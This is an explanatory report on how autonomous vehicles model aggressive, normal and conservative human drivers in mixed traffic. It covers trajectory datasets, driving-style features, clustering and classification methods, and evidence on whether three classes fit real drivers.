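# Modelling aggressive, normal and conservative human drivers for autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic

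## What is a driving style, and why does it matter to an autonomous vehicle?

A driving style is a person's habitual way of driving, such as the speed they prefer, the gap they leave and how firmly they brake. Researchers usually sort styles into three classes: aggressive, normal and conservative. Driving style matters to designers of autonomous vehicles (AVs), whose software does all the driving within set conditions, because AVs now share public roads with human-driven vehicles (HDVs), a situation called mixed traffic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AV has no direct access to what the people around it intend or prefer, and has to infer this from motion, context and traffic rules. A model of driving style is one way to make that inference.

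Suppose an AV is on the slip road of a busy motorway, and its lane ends in a couple of hundred metres. Traffic beside it is moving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and the gap between a lorry and the car behind it is just long enough to enter if the car's driver eases off a little. The AV should speed up and enter if the driver will ease off, but if the driver will accelerate to close the gap, it should let the car pass and try for the space behind it. Positions and speeds can be identical in the two cases, so the AV cannot tell them apart by measuring positions and speeds more precisely.

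*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes simulations of almost exactly this situation. The scenarios started with the same distances and speeds and differed only in the simulated drivers' time headway, the time a vehicle takes to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. Aggressive drivers kept a headway of about 1 second and conservative drivers about 2, or about 25 and 50 metres at the speed above. When the nearest driver was conservative, the AV accelerated and merged in front. When that driver was aggressive, the AV merged ahead of a more conservative driver farther back.

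### Habit, skill, state and intention

Many later papers quote the definition in *Behavioural correlates of individual differences in road traffic crash risk* (Elander, West and French, 1993), which describes driving style as the way people choose to drive, or the driving habits they have established over a period of years. In *A review of research on driving styles and road safety*, Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues (2015) compared this with eight other definitions and found that most shared three conditions: styles differ between people or groups, they are habitual, and they reflect conscious choice. They kept the first two conditions but dropped the third, because much habitual driving is automatic. They also dropped the "period of years", which would have meant that novice drivers have no style. Their resulting definition is a habitual way of driving that characterises a driver or a group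 of drivers.

The looser definition is more useful for an AV. The AV needs to predict whether the driver behind will close the gap, and that does not depend on whether the driver deliberately chose to drive that way.

Sagberg and colleagues also separate specific styles, such as habitual tailgating, from global styles, which are bundles of specific ones. "Aggressive" is a global label with two meanings. Hostile aggression is retaliation, such as gestures and angry honking. Instrumental aggression is weaving, tailgating or speeding to arrive sooner. Research on AVs mostly uses the word to describe visible motion, without claiming that the driver is angry. *Driving Style Classification using Deep Temporal Clustering with Enhanced Explainability*, by Feng, Ye and colleagues, gives the usual description. Aggressive driving involves risky speeding, abrupt speed changes, harsh acceleration and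 braking, and poor lane position. Conservative driving is the opposite, and moderate driving, which this report calls normal, is the reference between them. The normal class is therefore partly a catch-all for driving that fits neither of the other two, which matters later when researchers ask how well three classes fit real people.

Driving style is what a person routinely does at the wheel, as distinct from skill, which is how well they can drive. In *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style*, Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2017) give a panic reaction in a sudden emergency as an example of behaviour that is not part of a driver's style. Sagberg and colleagues argue, however, that skill influences style. Someone who judges closing speeds badly, for instance, may learn to leave more room.

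A passing state, such as fatigue or distraction, is harder to distinguish from style when observed from outside the car. In psychology the difference is clear because a state wears off while a habit recurs from trip to trip, but engineers often merge the two. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) reviews 200 driver models and uses "traits" for everything that affects how a driver carries out a manoeuvre, including style, fatigue and distraction. Merging them is practical because an AV that has tracked a car for twenty seconds cannot distinguish a habitual tailgater from a usually calm driver who is late for work, and may not need to for the next few seconds.

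The drawback is that the label may not last. In *Identification of dynamic driving styles based on behavioral primitives* (2026), 17 people drove the same simulated route, and most of them drove cautiously at the start and end and more aggressively in the middle. By the stricter definition, some of what such a study labels as style is the driver's response to a particular stretch of road.

Intention is also distinct from style. Brown and colleagues describe intentions as what a driver is trying to do, and traits as affecting how the driver will do it. Yielding to the merging AV is an intention that a conservative driver is more likely to form, but style does not guarantee it. An aggressive driver who is about to take the next exit may brake and open a generous gap, while a conservative driver who has not noticed the AV may leave none. An AV that assumes style determines intention will therefore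 sometimes be wrong.

### Where style shows, and how to measure it

Car following, lane changing and gap acceptance make up most of the motorway driving that style models describe. In car following, a driver stays in lane and adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead. The simplest models treat this almost as copying. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) adopts one in which the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay and with a fixed offset in distance. In lane changing, the driver must also decide whether the next lane is worth the move and consider how the move will affect the drivers already there. Gap acceptance is the judgement that a space is large enough to enter. A merging vehicle needs both a lead gap, to the vehicle that will be in front, and a lag gap, to the vehicle that will be behind. The other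 driver's style matters most for the lag gap, because that driver can enlarge or shrink it during the merge.

Four measures recur in the literature on these tasks. Post-encroachment time is defined using a conflict point, which is a spot where the paths of two vehicles cross or merge.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Time a vehicle takes to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now | 30 m behind the car ahead at 20 m/s: 1.5 s |
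| Time-to-collision (TTC) | Time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and course | 30 m gap, follower at 25 m/s, leader at 20 m/s: 30 ÷ 5 = 6 s |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Time between one vehicle leaving a conflict point and another reaching it | First car clears the point at 10.0 s, second arrives at 11.2 s: 1.2 s |
| Jerk | Rate at which acceleration changes | Braking builds from 0 to 3 m/s² in half a second: 6 m/s³ |

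A study that reports only TTC can miss tailgating, which time headway would show. Two cars travelling 10 metres apart at a steady 30 m/s have no TTC, because the gap between them is not closing. But the headway is only a third of a second, so the follower has almost no time to react if the leader brakes.

TTC and PET stand in for crashes, which are too rare to count in most experiments. *Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation Models*, from a project sponsored by the US Federal Highway Administration, lists both among the best available substitutes. It ties each measure to a conflict, an interaction in which one vehicle must take evasive action to avoid a collision. *Breaking down video based conflict monitoring*, by the engineering consultancy Kittelson, gives some evidence that conflicts are related to crashes. It describes work in Pennsylvania in which reviewers checked 100 video-flagged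 events at each intersection and found a strong correlation between confirmed conflicts and five years of crash records. That result concerns intersections, and it does not show how many crashes a given improvement in simulated TTC would prevent.

Jerk is mainly a measure of comfort, but it also reflects driving style. Itkonen and colleagues put 15 drivers in a simulator behind a car that kept changing speed between standstill and 80 km/h, and asked them to keep whatever gap felt appropriate. Some stayed close and drove jerkily, because a short gap forces a quick response to every change ahead, while others hung back and smoothed the changes out. Average headway accounted for 68% of the variation between drivers in average jerk. Self-reported driving experience had little or no relation to headway or jerk, which fits the view that these are preferences more than skills, though 15 people are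 too few to settle that. The researchers called the two styles "intensive" and "calm" to avoid suggesting that the close followers were angry.

### The cost of assuming that everyone drives alike

The simplest approach for an AV's designers is to assume that every nearby driver behaves in the same typical way. On the slip road, the AV may then hold back for a driver who would have yielded, run out of lane and have to join at a much lower speed. This wastes time and may add risk, since other drivers must react to a slow vehicle entering fast traffic. The AV may also pull out in front of a driver who will not yield, forcing that driver to brake hard.

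*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) reproduced both errors in simulation. The AV had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway within a kilometre. A run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed below 15 m/s. One version of the planning software assumed that every driver was normal. It often reached the far lane, but with many safety violations. Another version allowed for variety among drivers but treated it as random noise that changed at every moment, so it learned nothing about any particular driver. That version could achieve high safety, but it reached the far lane in at most 80% of runs.

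An earlier study, *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017), compared the planner that assumes every driver is normal with one that knew each driver's true settings. In the scenario where drivers' characteristics varied independently of one another, and with hard braking held at one event every two runs for both planners, the informed planner reached the target lane 9.0 seconds sooner on average, cutting the time by 50%. With the average time fixed at 10 seconds instead, the informed planner halved the number of hard brakes.

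These figures are upper limits, because no real AV will know its neighbours' true settings. The simulated drivers also followed simple formulas, and the simulation ruled out crashes by design. The two studies are better evidence for the direction of the errors than for their size on a real road.

An AV also cannot always learn a driver's style by watching for long enough beforehand. Sunberg and colleagues noted that their simulated drivers spent most of the time near their preferred speed. This made that speed easy to estimate but revealed little about the more important question of how the driver would react to the AV. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) makes a similar point about intersections, where the predicted paths of a conservative and an aggressive driver can look much the same until the AV approaches. The AV therefore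 tends to get the useful evidence only after it has begun to commit itself.

A minor collision in February 2016 shows what can happen outside a simulator when an autonomous vehicle's software relies too much on other drivers to yield. One of Google's test cars had to move left within a wide lane to get around sandbags at a storm drain, according to the German broadcaster DW, and it struck the side of a passing bus. The car was travelling at 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph, and nobody was hurt. IndustryWeek's *Google Racks Up Its First Self-Driving Accident* reports that the software had predicted that the bus would yield. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, had expected the same, according to a Google monthly report quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Google self-driving car collides with bus*. Google then changed the software to make it less likely to predict that buses and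 other large vehicles would yield. This is a crude model of driving style because it assigns a habit to a group of drivers instead of estimating it for each one.

### Who is predicting whom

The collision probably involved two failed predictions. The car's software was wrong about what the bus driver would do, and Google supposed in its account that the driver had expected the car to stay where it was.

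*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the two directions in terms of information. As a receiver, the AV has to interpret other drivers' cues, and if it misjudges how aggressive they are, it becomes unsafe or too conservative. As a sender, it has to move in ways that other drivers can interpret. It fails as a sender if it wavers between yielding and passing. In the paper's example, it also fails if it waits a strict three seconds at every stop sign, because the drivers around it wonder why it is not moving. "Predictability" can refer to either direction, so a claim that a model improves it means little unless we know whether the AV is predicting other drivers or they are predicting the AV.

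A model of human driving styles directly affects only how the AV predicts people. It may not help people predict the AV, and it could even make that harder. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making*, the AV kept updating its estimate of each driver's style and revised its choice of gap accordingly. This is sensible planning, but to the driver alongside, the AV may seem to start merging and then back out. Conversely, an AV that always merges in the same plain way might be easy to anticipate even if it has no model of its neighbours' styles.

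*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) offers some evidence that an AV designed to account for how other drivers respond can still be hard for those drivers to predict. People drove in a simulated motorway scene while an AV with this kind of controller merged from an on-ramp. Several found it hard to read. One complained of "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour", and another could not tell whether it was going to accelerate or stop. Their responses also differed. Of 13 participants, five said that they had taken the initiative and seven described their own reaction as more conservative. The group is small and these are self-reports, but if people who cannot read the AV respond in opposite ways, their behaviour becomes harder for the AV to predict, however good its model of their usual style.

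## How are drivers measured and sorted into the three classes?

Most studies of driving style follow roughly the same procedure. Researchers record how vehicles move, cut the recordings into events such as car following, and compute features such as average headway. They then put the features on a common scale, group the drivers and name the groups. Every step involves a choice, so two teams can give the same driver different labels.

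### Recording the traffic

Researchers usually measure driving from a vehicle's trajectory, which is a list of its positions at short, regular intervals. Studies of motorway driving often use NGSIM and highD, two public collections of trajectories filmed from above.

NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) was a US government programme that filmed traffic from tall buildings. The Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) describes eight cameras on a 36-storey building in Los Angeles, and the agency's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) describes seven on a 30-storey building near San Francisco. For *The highD Dataset* (2018), Krajewski, Bock and colleagues filmed traffic from a drone hovering beside German motorways, high enough that drivers would hardly notice it.

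| | NGSIM US-101 | NGSIM I-80 | highD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Los Angeles | Emeryville, California | Six sites around Cologne |
| Date | June 2005 | April 2005 | 2017–2018 |
| Length of road | 640 m | 500 m | 420 m |
| Recording time | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 16.5 hours |
| Positions per second | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Traffic | Congestion building up, then full | Congestion building up, then full | Mostly faster-moving |

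*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) reports that the highD recordings contain about 90,000 cars and 20,000 trucks but little slow traffic. Drivers in the two collections therefore face different constraints. Someone who likes to drive fast has few chances to do so in a Los Angeles rush hour.

Both collections show each driver only briefly. The median vehicle in highD is visible for 13.6 seconds, and a car moving at 10 m/s on the US-101 stretch is in view for about a minute. Neither collection links separate appearances of the same driver, so researchers cannot use them to tell a habit from a passing state. Krajewski and colleagues counted 5,600 complete lane changes among 110,000 vehicles, about one for every 20, so most drivers have no lane change to measure.

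*I-24 MOTION* (2023) presents trajectories from a newer installation that covers a longer stretch of road, 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of an American motorway. A car at 25 m/s takes about four and a half minutes to drive it. Studies with driving simulators or instrumented cars can follow a known person for much longer, but they involve far fewer people, who know they are being recorded.

Trajectories also contain errors, which affect acceleration much more than position because acceleration is calculated from changes in speed, and speed from changes in position. In NGSIM, a position can be wrong by about 10 cm. Over a tenth of a second, that error shifts the calculated speed by 1 m/s, and a 1 m/s shift over the next tenth looks like an acceleration of 10 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, describe false spikes of 20 m/s² in the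 raw data, and Krajewski and colleagues mention recorded collisions that never happened.

Researchers smooth the data before using them, and the smoothing affects the result. When Abassi and colleagues prepared the same NGSIM data in two reasonable ways, the standard deviation of acceleration was 2.22 m/s² in one version and 1.50 m/s² in the other. Unsteady acceleration is a common sign of aggression, so a cut-off chosen on one version would mislabel drivers in the other.

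### Choosing events and features

The next step is to select comparable stretches of driving. To isolate car following, Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Autopilot*, kept only highD vehicles that followed the same leader for at least 10 seconds without changing lane, at 6 m/s or more. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026) instead treats each lane change as a separate sample.

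This choice determines what the label describes. Depending on the study, "aggressive" may describe a single press of the accelerator, a manoeuvre, one vehicle's passage through the camera's view, or a driver.

Speed, acceleration and time headway are the most familiar features. *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) compared the three styles on them using both NGSIM motorway datasets. Aggressive drivers had higher speeds, larger accelerations and shorter headways. Conservative drivers showed the reverse, and normal drivers fell in between on all three. The researchers took speed, acceleration and headway to reflect concern for travel time, comfort and safety, respectively. They used the pattern in designing a game-theoretic planner for AVs.

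The pattern is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In describing the comparison, Hang and colleagues do not explain how they had sorted the drivers. If they used speed, acceleration and headway, the groups were bound to differ on those measures. Average speed is also a doubtful sign of driving style in these recordings, because congestion was building up. A driver who passed the Los Angeles cameras at 7:50 could probably go faster than one who passed at 8:30, whatever their habits.

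Researchers disagree about which features indicate aggression. Cheung, Bera and colleagues, in *Classifying Driver Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, cite one study in which sideways jerk from changing lanes was more closely related to aggression than jerk along the lane. They cite another in which braking was a poor indicator of aggression and throttle opening was a better one. Hang and colleagues describe aggressive drivers as frequently adjusting the steering wheel, throttle and brake. Part of this disagreement does not matter to an AV, because throttle, brake and steering readings come from inside a vehicle and so don't help in judging other drivers, as Woo, Ji and colleagues (2018) point out in *Dynamic State Estimation of Driving Style Based on Driving Risk Feature*.

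Cheung and colleagues tested features that are visible from outside. They turned NGSIM trajectories into animated videos and asked 100 people to rate the highlighted driver on six qualities, including "aggressive" and "careful". They started with ten candidate features and applied the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak features to zero. Five features survived:

- drifting from side to side within the lane
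- speed relative to slower neighbours, with near ones counting more
- distance to the car ahead
- average speed
- sideways jerk

Jerk along the lane dropped out of the final formula for "aggressive", in which relative speed had by far the largest weight, at 4.04, against 1.63 for drifting and 0.88 for sideways jerk. Average speed had a negative weight, which suggests that viewers judged drivers more by their speed relative to the surrounding traffic than by their speed alone. The formula's predictions were off by an average of 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. But the ratings measure how aggressive a driver looks to an onlooker, which is not quite the information a merging AV needs.

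Woo and colleagues reached a different ranking in a simulator study in which ten people followed a car they could not overtake. The participants drove first without instructions, then when told to "drive cautiously", and finally when told to "hurry". The researchers labelled these runs normal, cautious and aggressive. The average gap was 56.5 metres in normal runs, 66.1 in cautious ones and 36.1 in aggressive ones.

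The researchers then tried to recover the labels from one feature at a time. They scored the results with F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Guessing among three equally common classes would give an F1 of about 33%. The gap alone scored 51.8%, while relative speed alone scored 27.9%, no better than guessing. This makes sense because drivers stuck behind another car have to match its speed on average, however impatient they are. The best set of features, which combined the gap, relative speed and a measure of collision risk, scored 71.0%.

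Relative speed was the strongest sign in one study and the weakest in the other, most likely because the driving tasks differed. Drivers on the six-lane I-80 could show impatience by passing other cars, while Woo's drivers could show it only by closing the gap. Features that identify aggressive drivers in one task may therefore fail to identify them in another.

### Scaling, with a worked example

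Features come in different units, so a method that combines them needs a common scale to keep the feature with the largest numbers from dominating. For example, *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts samples using sums of squared speed and squared acceleration. In raw units, a speed of 30 m/s would contribute 900 and a brisk acceleration of 2 m/s² only 4.

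The usual remedy is the standardised score:

score = (driver's value − average of all drivers) ÷ standard deviation of all drivers

Abassi and colleagues score each driver's aggressiveness by how much their acceleration varies, with 0 as the average and +1 as one standard deviation above it. Cheung and colleagues instead scale each feature by its 5th and 95th percentiles, so a few extreme values have less effect.

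As an invented example, suppose that drivers on a motorway average 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 3. Their typical acceleration, ignoring direction, averages 0.40 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.10, and their time headway averages 1.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.4. A short headway indicates aggression, so the sign of the headway score is reversed.

| Driver | Speed (score) | Acceleration (score) | Headway (reversed score) | Average score |
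|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 33 m/s (+1.0) | 0.55 m/s² (+1.5) | 1.00 s (+1.5) | +1.33 |
| Ben | 31.5 m/s (+0.5) | 0.50 m/s² (+1.0) | 1.48 s (+0.3) | +0.60 |
| Cleo | 27 m/s (−1.0) | 0.32 m/s² (−0.8) | 2.08 s (−1.2) | −1.00 |

If the researcher calls drivers above +0.75 aggressive, those below −0.75 conservative and the rest normal, Ana is aggressive, Ben normal and Cleo conservative. With cut-offs of +0.5 and −0.5, Ben becomes aggressive and the other two keep their labels. If the researcher keeps these narrower cut-offs but leaves out acceleration, perhaps because the data are too noisy, Ben's average falls to +0.4 and he is normal again, even though his driving is the same in all three cases.

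### Grouping the drivers

Five kinds of method are common, and they differ in what they require.

| Method | What it needs | Can an AV use it on a neighbour? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | Cut-offs that a researcher chooses | Yes, if the features are visible from outside |
| Clustering | Features from many drivers, and a number of groups | Yes, once the groups exist |
| Questionnaire | The driver's own answers | No |
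| Trained classifier | Many examples that already have labels | Only if its inputs are visible from outside |
| Graph measures | Positions of all nearby vehicles over time | Yes |

**Fixed thresholds** are the easiest to understand and check. Selvaraj and colleagues assumed that aggressive drivers aim for a headway of 1 second or less, normal drivers about 1.5 seconds, and conservative drivers 1.8 seconds or more, based on earlier work on simulated traffic. Because an aggressive driver sometimes drives normally, they first labelled each moment's action by the headway it was leading towards, then classified the driver by the mix of labels over the whole recording.

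This labelling produced about 924,000 aggressive, 1.4 million normal and 863,000 conservative labels from roughly 2.6 million data points. There are more labels than data points because some actions fitted two styles. The researchers report that 73% of the aggressive actions were accelerations and 85% of the conservative ones were braking. These shares mostly follow from the rule, since in most of its branches accelerating counts as aggressive and braking as conservative.

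**Clustering** sets the boundaries between classes from the data. The simplest version, k-means, starts with one centre for each group, assigns each driver to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its drivers, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher still chooses the number of groups. The 2026 lane-change study chose three to obtain aggressive, normal and conservative styles, so the number of styles in its results is an assumption.

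Many studies first simplify the features with principal component analysis (PCA), because features often overlap. For example, people who accelerate hard tend to brake hard too. PCA replaces the features with weighted sums of them, called components. The weights of the first component are set so that drivers differ on it as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Researchers usually keep only the first few. The average score in the example above gave all three features equal weight, whereas PCA would have calculated the weights from the data. However, the components don't necessarily measure aggression. If drivers in a recording differ mainly because some met a traffic jam, the first component will mostly measure the effect of the jam.

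A Gaussian mixture model goes further than k-means by allowing groups to overlap and to have different shapes. It treats the population as a blend of several bell-shaped clouds. For a driver with features x, the probability of belonging to group k is

P(k given x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all groups

where πₖ is the group's share of all drivers, μₖ its centre, Σₖ its spread and orientation, and N the height of the bell-shaped cloud at x. Ben might come out as 60% normal and 40% aggressive. An AV could use those two probabilities directly, which would be more informative than a single label that hides how close the call was.

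Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring User Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles*, used PCA and then a Gaussian mixture to sort 34 people, young and mostly male, into aggressive, moderate and conservative groups based on their driving in a simulator. The researchers chose these methods to avoid subjective bias. The methods do prevent anyone from assigning a driver's class by eye, but the researchers still had to choose the features and the number of groups. The sample is also small, because even with only two principal components, a mixture of three groups with unrestricted shapes has 17 parameters to estimate, or one for every two participants. The groups may be useful for comparing people within that experiment, but they are a poor basis for cut-offs to apply to drivers in general.

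**Questionnaires** come from psychology and long predate AVs. *CMetric* (Chandra, Bhattacharya et al., 2020) summarises several. The Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory measures eight styles, including anxious, angry, patient and careful. The Driving Style Questionnaire has six dimensions, including speed, calmness and planning. The Driving Anger Scale asks people how angry 14 situations would make them. Questionnaires can measure habits and feelings that cameras cannot record, but an AV cannot give one to the drivers around it, and answers on six or eight dimensions do not convert neatly into three classes.

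**Trained classifiers** learn from labelled examples. Woo and colleagues used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes while allowing some examples to fall on the wrong side. Later researchers used neural networks. *Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting* (2025) describes one that takes a sequence of signals from a car's internal data network as input.

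Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information*, used a language model to help train a support vector machine. The language model wrote short descriptions of the driving from speed, acceleration and distance data, as an expert might. These descriptions helped set how much error the support vector machine tolerated for each training example. The finished classifier runs on vehicle data alone. It reached F1 scores of 90.2% for car following and 91.0% for lane changing.

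These scores are much higher than the 71.0% of Woo and colleagues, but the two studies used different drivers, labels and data, so the difference does not measure progress. The scores show how well a classifier reproduces its labels, so they are no more meaningful than the labels. Chen and colleagues designed their classifier to run on data from the car's own network, so it is better suited to classifying the car's own driver than the drivers of nearby cars.

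### Reading style from a network of positions

In CMetric, Chandra and colleagues represent traffic as a graph in which each vehicle is a point and a link joins any two vehicles within a set distance of each other. They then track two measures of each vehicle's position in the graph. The method does not need labelled examples or data from inside the car.

Closeness centrality measures how near a vehicle is to all the others:

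closeness = (number of vehicles − 1) ÷ (sum of the shortest path lengths to all other vehicles)

If three cars are in a line, 10 metres apart, the middle car has a closeness of 2 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.10, and each end car has 2 ÷ (10 + 20) = 0.067. The value changes as a car moves towards the middle of the traffic or away from it. Degree centrality is a running count of the new neighbours a vehicle has met while travelling faster than them. It rises as a car passes other vehicles and stays flat if it passes none. The count requires both positions and speeds, but the speeds can be calculated from successive positions.

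CMetric converts these curves into styles by fixed rules. A steep rise in degree indicates speeding, which here means driving faster than neighbouring vehicles, not breaking the speed limit. A rapid change in closeness indicates overtaking or a sudden lane change, and repeated peaks and troughs indicate weaving. If both curves are flat, CMetric classes the driver as conservative. One weakness is that closeness depends on everyone's position, so a driver's closeness changes when other cars move around them, even if they hold a steady speed in one lane.

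A follow-up paper, *StylePredict* (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2020), applied the approach to recordings from Pittsburgh, New Delhi, Beijing and Singapore. Volunteers marked when an aggressive manoeuvre began and ended, and the researchers compared the average marked time with when their measure peaked. The average difference ranged from 0.06 seconds for weaving in New Delhi to 1.28 seconds for weaving in Singapore, where the video had only two frames per second.

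The test shows that the measure correctly identifies when a manoeuvre happens once people agree that it is aggressive, but not how often the measure would label a careful driver aggressive. The researchers did not use classification accuracy because, for a method built on rules, it "always turns out to be 100%", so it could not show whether the rules are right. CMetric also leaves out tailgating, although headway is the main sign of aggression in many other studies, and it had been evaluated only on straight roads.

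### Naming the groups

Clustering produces numbered groups, and researchers have to decide which one to call aggressive. They usually compare the centres of the groups and choose the one with the riskiest or strongest behaviour. "Aggressive" then means "the most aggressive group in this data set", and that group can be any size.

Abassi and colleagues estimated how strongly each of 3,050 drivers in the NGSIM dataset accelerated or braked in response to a difference in speed from the car ahead. They then used a Gaussian mixture model to classify 129 drivers as conservative, 1,378 as normal and 1,543 (51%) as aggressive. The average strength of response was 0.76 for conservative drivers, 1.20 for normal and 1.31 for aggressive, so the normal and aggressive groups differed little on this measure.

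Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *HAD-Gen*, used headway and closing speed from drone recordings of motorway traffic to calculate the share of time each vehicle spent at low, medium and high risk. They then grouped the vehicles by k-means, which produced 2,297 cautious vehicles, 7,776 normal ones and 7 aggressive ones (0.07%). By the statistical measures they used, k-means separated the groups better than the two other clustering methods they tried. Well-separated groups can still be very unequal in size, because a few extreme vehicles far from all the others form a distinct cluster.

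Some of the gap between 51% and 0.07% may reflect real differences between the roads and their traffic, but the studies also measured different things. Explaining the gap would not establish whether either set of classes describes real drivers. AV software would predict that about half of nearby drivers are aggressive if it were built on the first set of labels, and almost none if it were built on the second.

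*StyleVLA* (2026) sets the style labels before generating trajectories, rather than naming groups afterwards. A motion planner drives through each recorded scene in five preset styles, so every trajectory has a known label. In dense traffic, styles such as "sporty" and "comfort" sometimes produced identical motion because there was no room to drive differently. *StyleVLA* removed the samples whose motion did not clearly match the assigned style. This gives a classifier clearer training examples, but an AV in dense traffic will also encounter the ambiguous cases.

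## Do three classes describe real drivers well?

Three classes are a useful shorthand, but they do not seem to match natural divisions between drivers. Researchers who inferred the number of groups from data have found anywhere from three to ten, and many drivers change class within a day.

### The case for three classes

*Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting* notes that most earlier work used two or three categories. Such labels are easy to interpret, so an engineer can quickly see whether a simulated "aggressive" driver behaves as intended. They also need little data. In *Estimating the Necessary Amount of Driving Data for Assessing Driving Behavior*, most drivers' speeding and phone use reached a stable average only after roughly 50 to 120 trips. An AV that sees a car for a few seconds cannot measure such averages, but it may be able to tell that the car is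 following unusually closely.

Classes also make simulated traffic easy to control, because a tester can choose which kinds of driver the AV will meet. In *HAD-Gen*, Wang and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain recorded driving, to give each of their three classes its own preferences. The aggressive drivers tend to change lanes abruptly and stray from the lane centre, while the normal and cautious ones favour lower speeds and gentler acceleration. However, the aggressive preferences were learned from only seven vehicles.

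Three settings can be too few even for this purpose. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* ranks the lane changes within each class and selects three levels of intensity, which makes nine settings.

### Choosing the number of groups

K-means clustering always returns the number of groups requested, so getting three groups does not show that there are three kinds of driver. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) used k-means to sort 20 drivers into mild, normal and dynamic groups. The groups overlapped heavily, and the most aggressive one contained only one driver.

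The elbow method is one of several ways to choose the number of driver groups. The researcher adds up the squared distances between drivers and the centres of their groups. This total keeps falling as groups are added, so the researcher looks for the point where the fall levels off. If the curve bends gradually, the researcher has to judge where that point is.

The silhouette score measures how well each driver fits their group. *Driver-Specific Risk Recognition in Interactive Driving Scenarios using Graph Representation* (2021) defines it using a, the driver's average distance from others in the same group, and b, the average distance from the nearest other group:

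silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

Silhouette scores run from −1 to +1, and researchers average them over all drivers. If a driver's own group is at an average distance of 1 and the nearest other group is at 3, the score is 0.67. At a score of 0.1, the nearest other group is only about 11% farther away than the driver's own. The score needs at least two groups, so researchers cannot use it to test whether drivers form one continuous spread.

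Information criteria apply to models that assign probabilities, such as the Gaussian mixture. They reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L  
BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of parameters, n the number of drivers and L the likelihood of the data under the model. Lower values of either criterion are better. The three-group mixture described earlier for 34 drivers has 17 parameters when it uses two components, and a fourth group would bring that to 23. The extra group would be justified only if it raised 2 ln L by more than 12 under AIC or more than 21 under BIC, so the two criteria can disagree. Both can compare one group with several, but a mixture may need several groups just to fit a skewed continuous distribution.

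These methods do sometimes produce three classes. In *The Analysis of Classification and Spatiotemporal Distribution Characteristics* (2022), Liu, Yu and colleagues applied the elbow method to 34,167 ride-hailing drivers in Chengdu, China, and chose three groups: 19% aggressive, 54% normal and 27% cautious.

Other studies found more than three groups. *Highly Robust Clustering of GPS Driver Data* (2016) usually found four, and *Clusters of Driving Behavior from Observational Smartphone Data* (2017) found five. *MetaFollower* (2024) cites work that identified four car-following styles in data from the AV company Waymo. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022) also found four groups. Two of them preferred similar speeds, between 28 and 33 m/s, but different following distances. It is not obvious how to represent that difference on a single scale from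 conservative to aggressive.

The number of driver groups found can depend on the clustering method. *Driver Profiling and Bayesian Workload Estimation Using Naturalistic Peripheral Detection Study Data* (2023) applied three methods to the same answers to the Driving Style Questionnaire. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, gave three groups. A Gaussian mixture model gave ten, and k-means gave no clear number. The researchers concluded that the groups were not clearly separated.

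*Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline* supports the same conclusion. The elbow method suggested four groups among its 51 drivers, but the silhouette score was only 0.10 to 0.11, and one group had two members and another had three. Wang and colleagues reported a much higher silhouette score of 0.83 for their three classes, but that score is an average over about 10,000 vehicles and shows almost nothing about the seven aggressive ones.

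### How much one driver changes

The Chengdu study also tested whether drivers stay in the same class throughout the day. Liu and colleagues divided one day into rush hour, a quieter period and night, and clustered the drivers separately in each. Of the 3,130 drivers recorded in all three periods, 31.79% stayed in the same class and 3.93% switched between aggressive and cautious.

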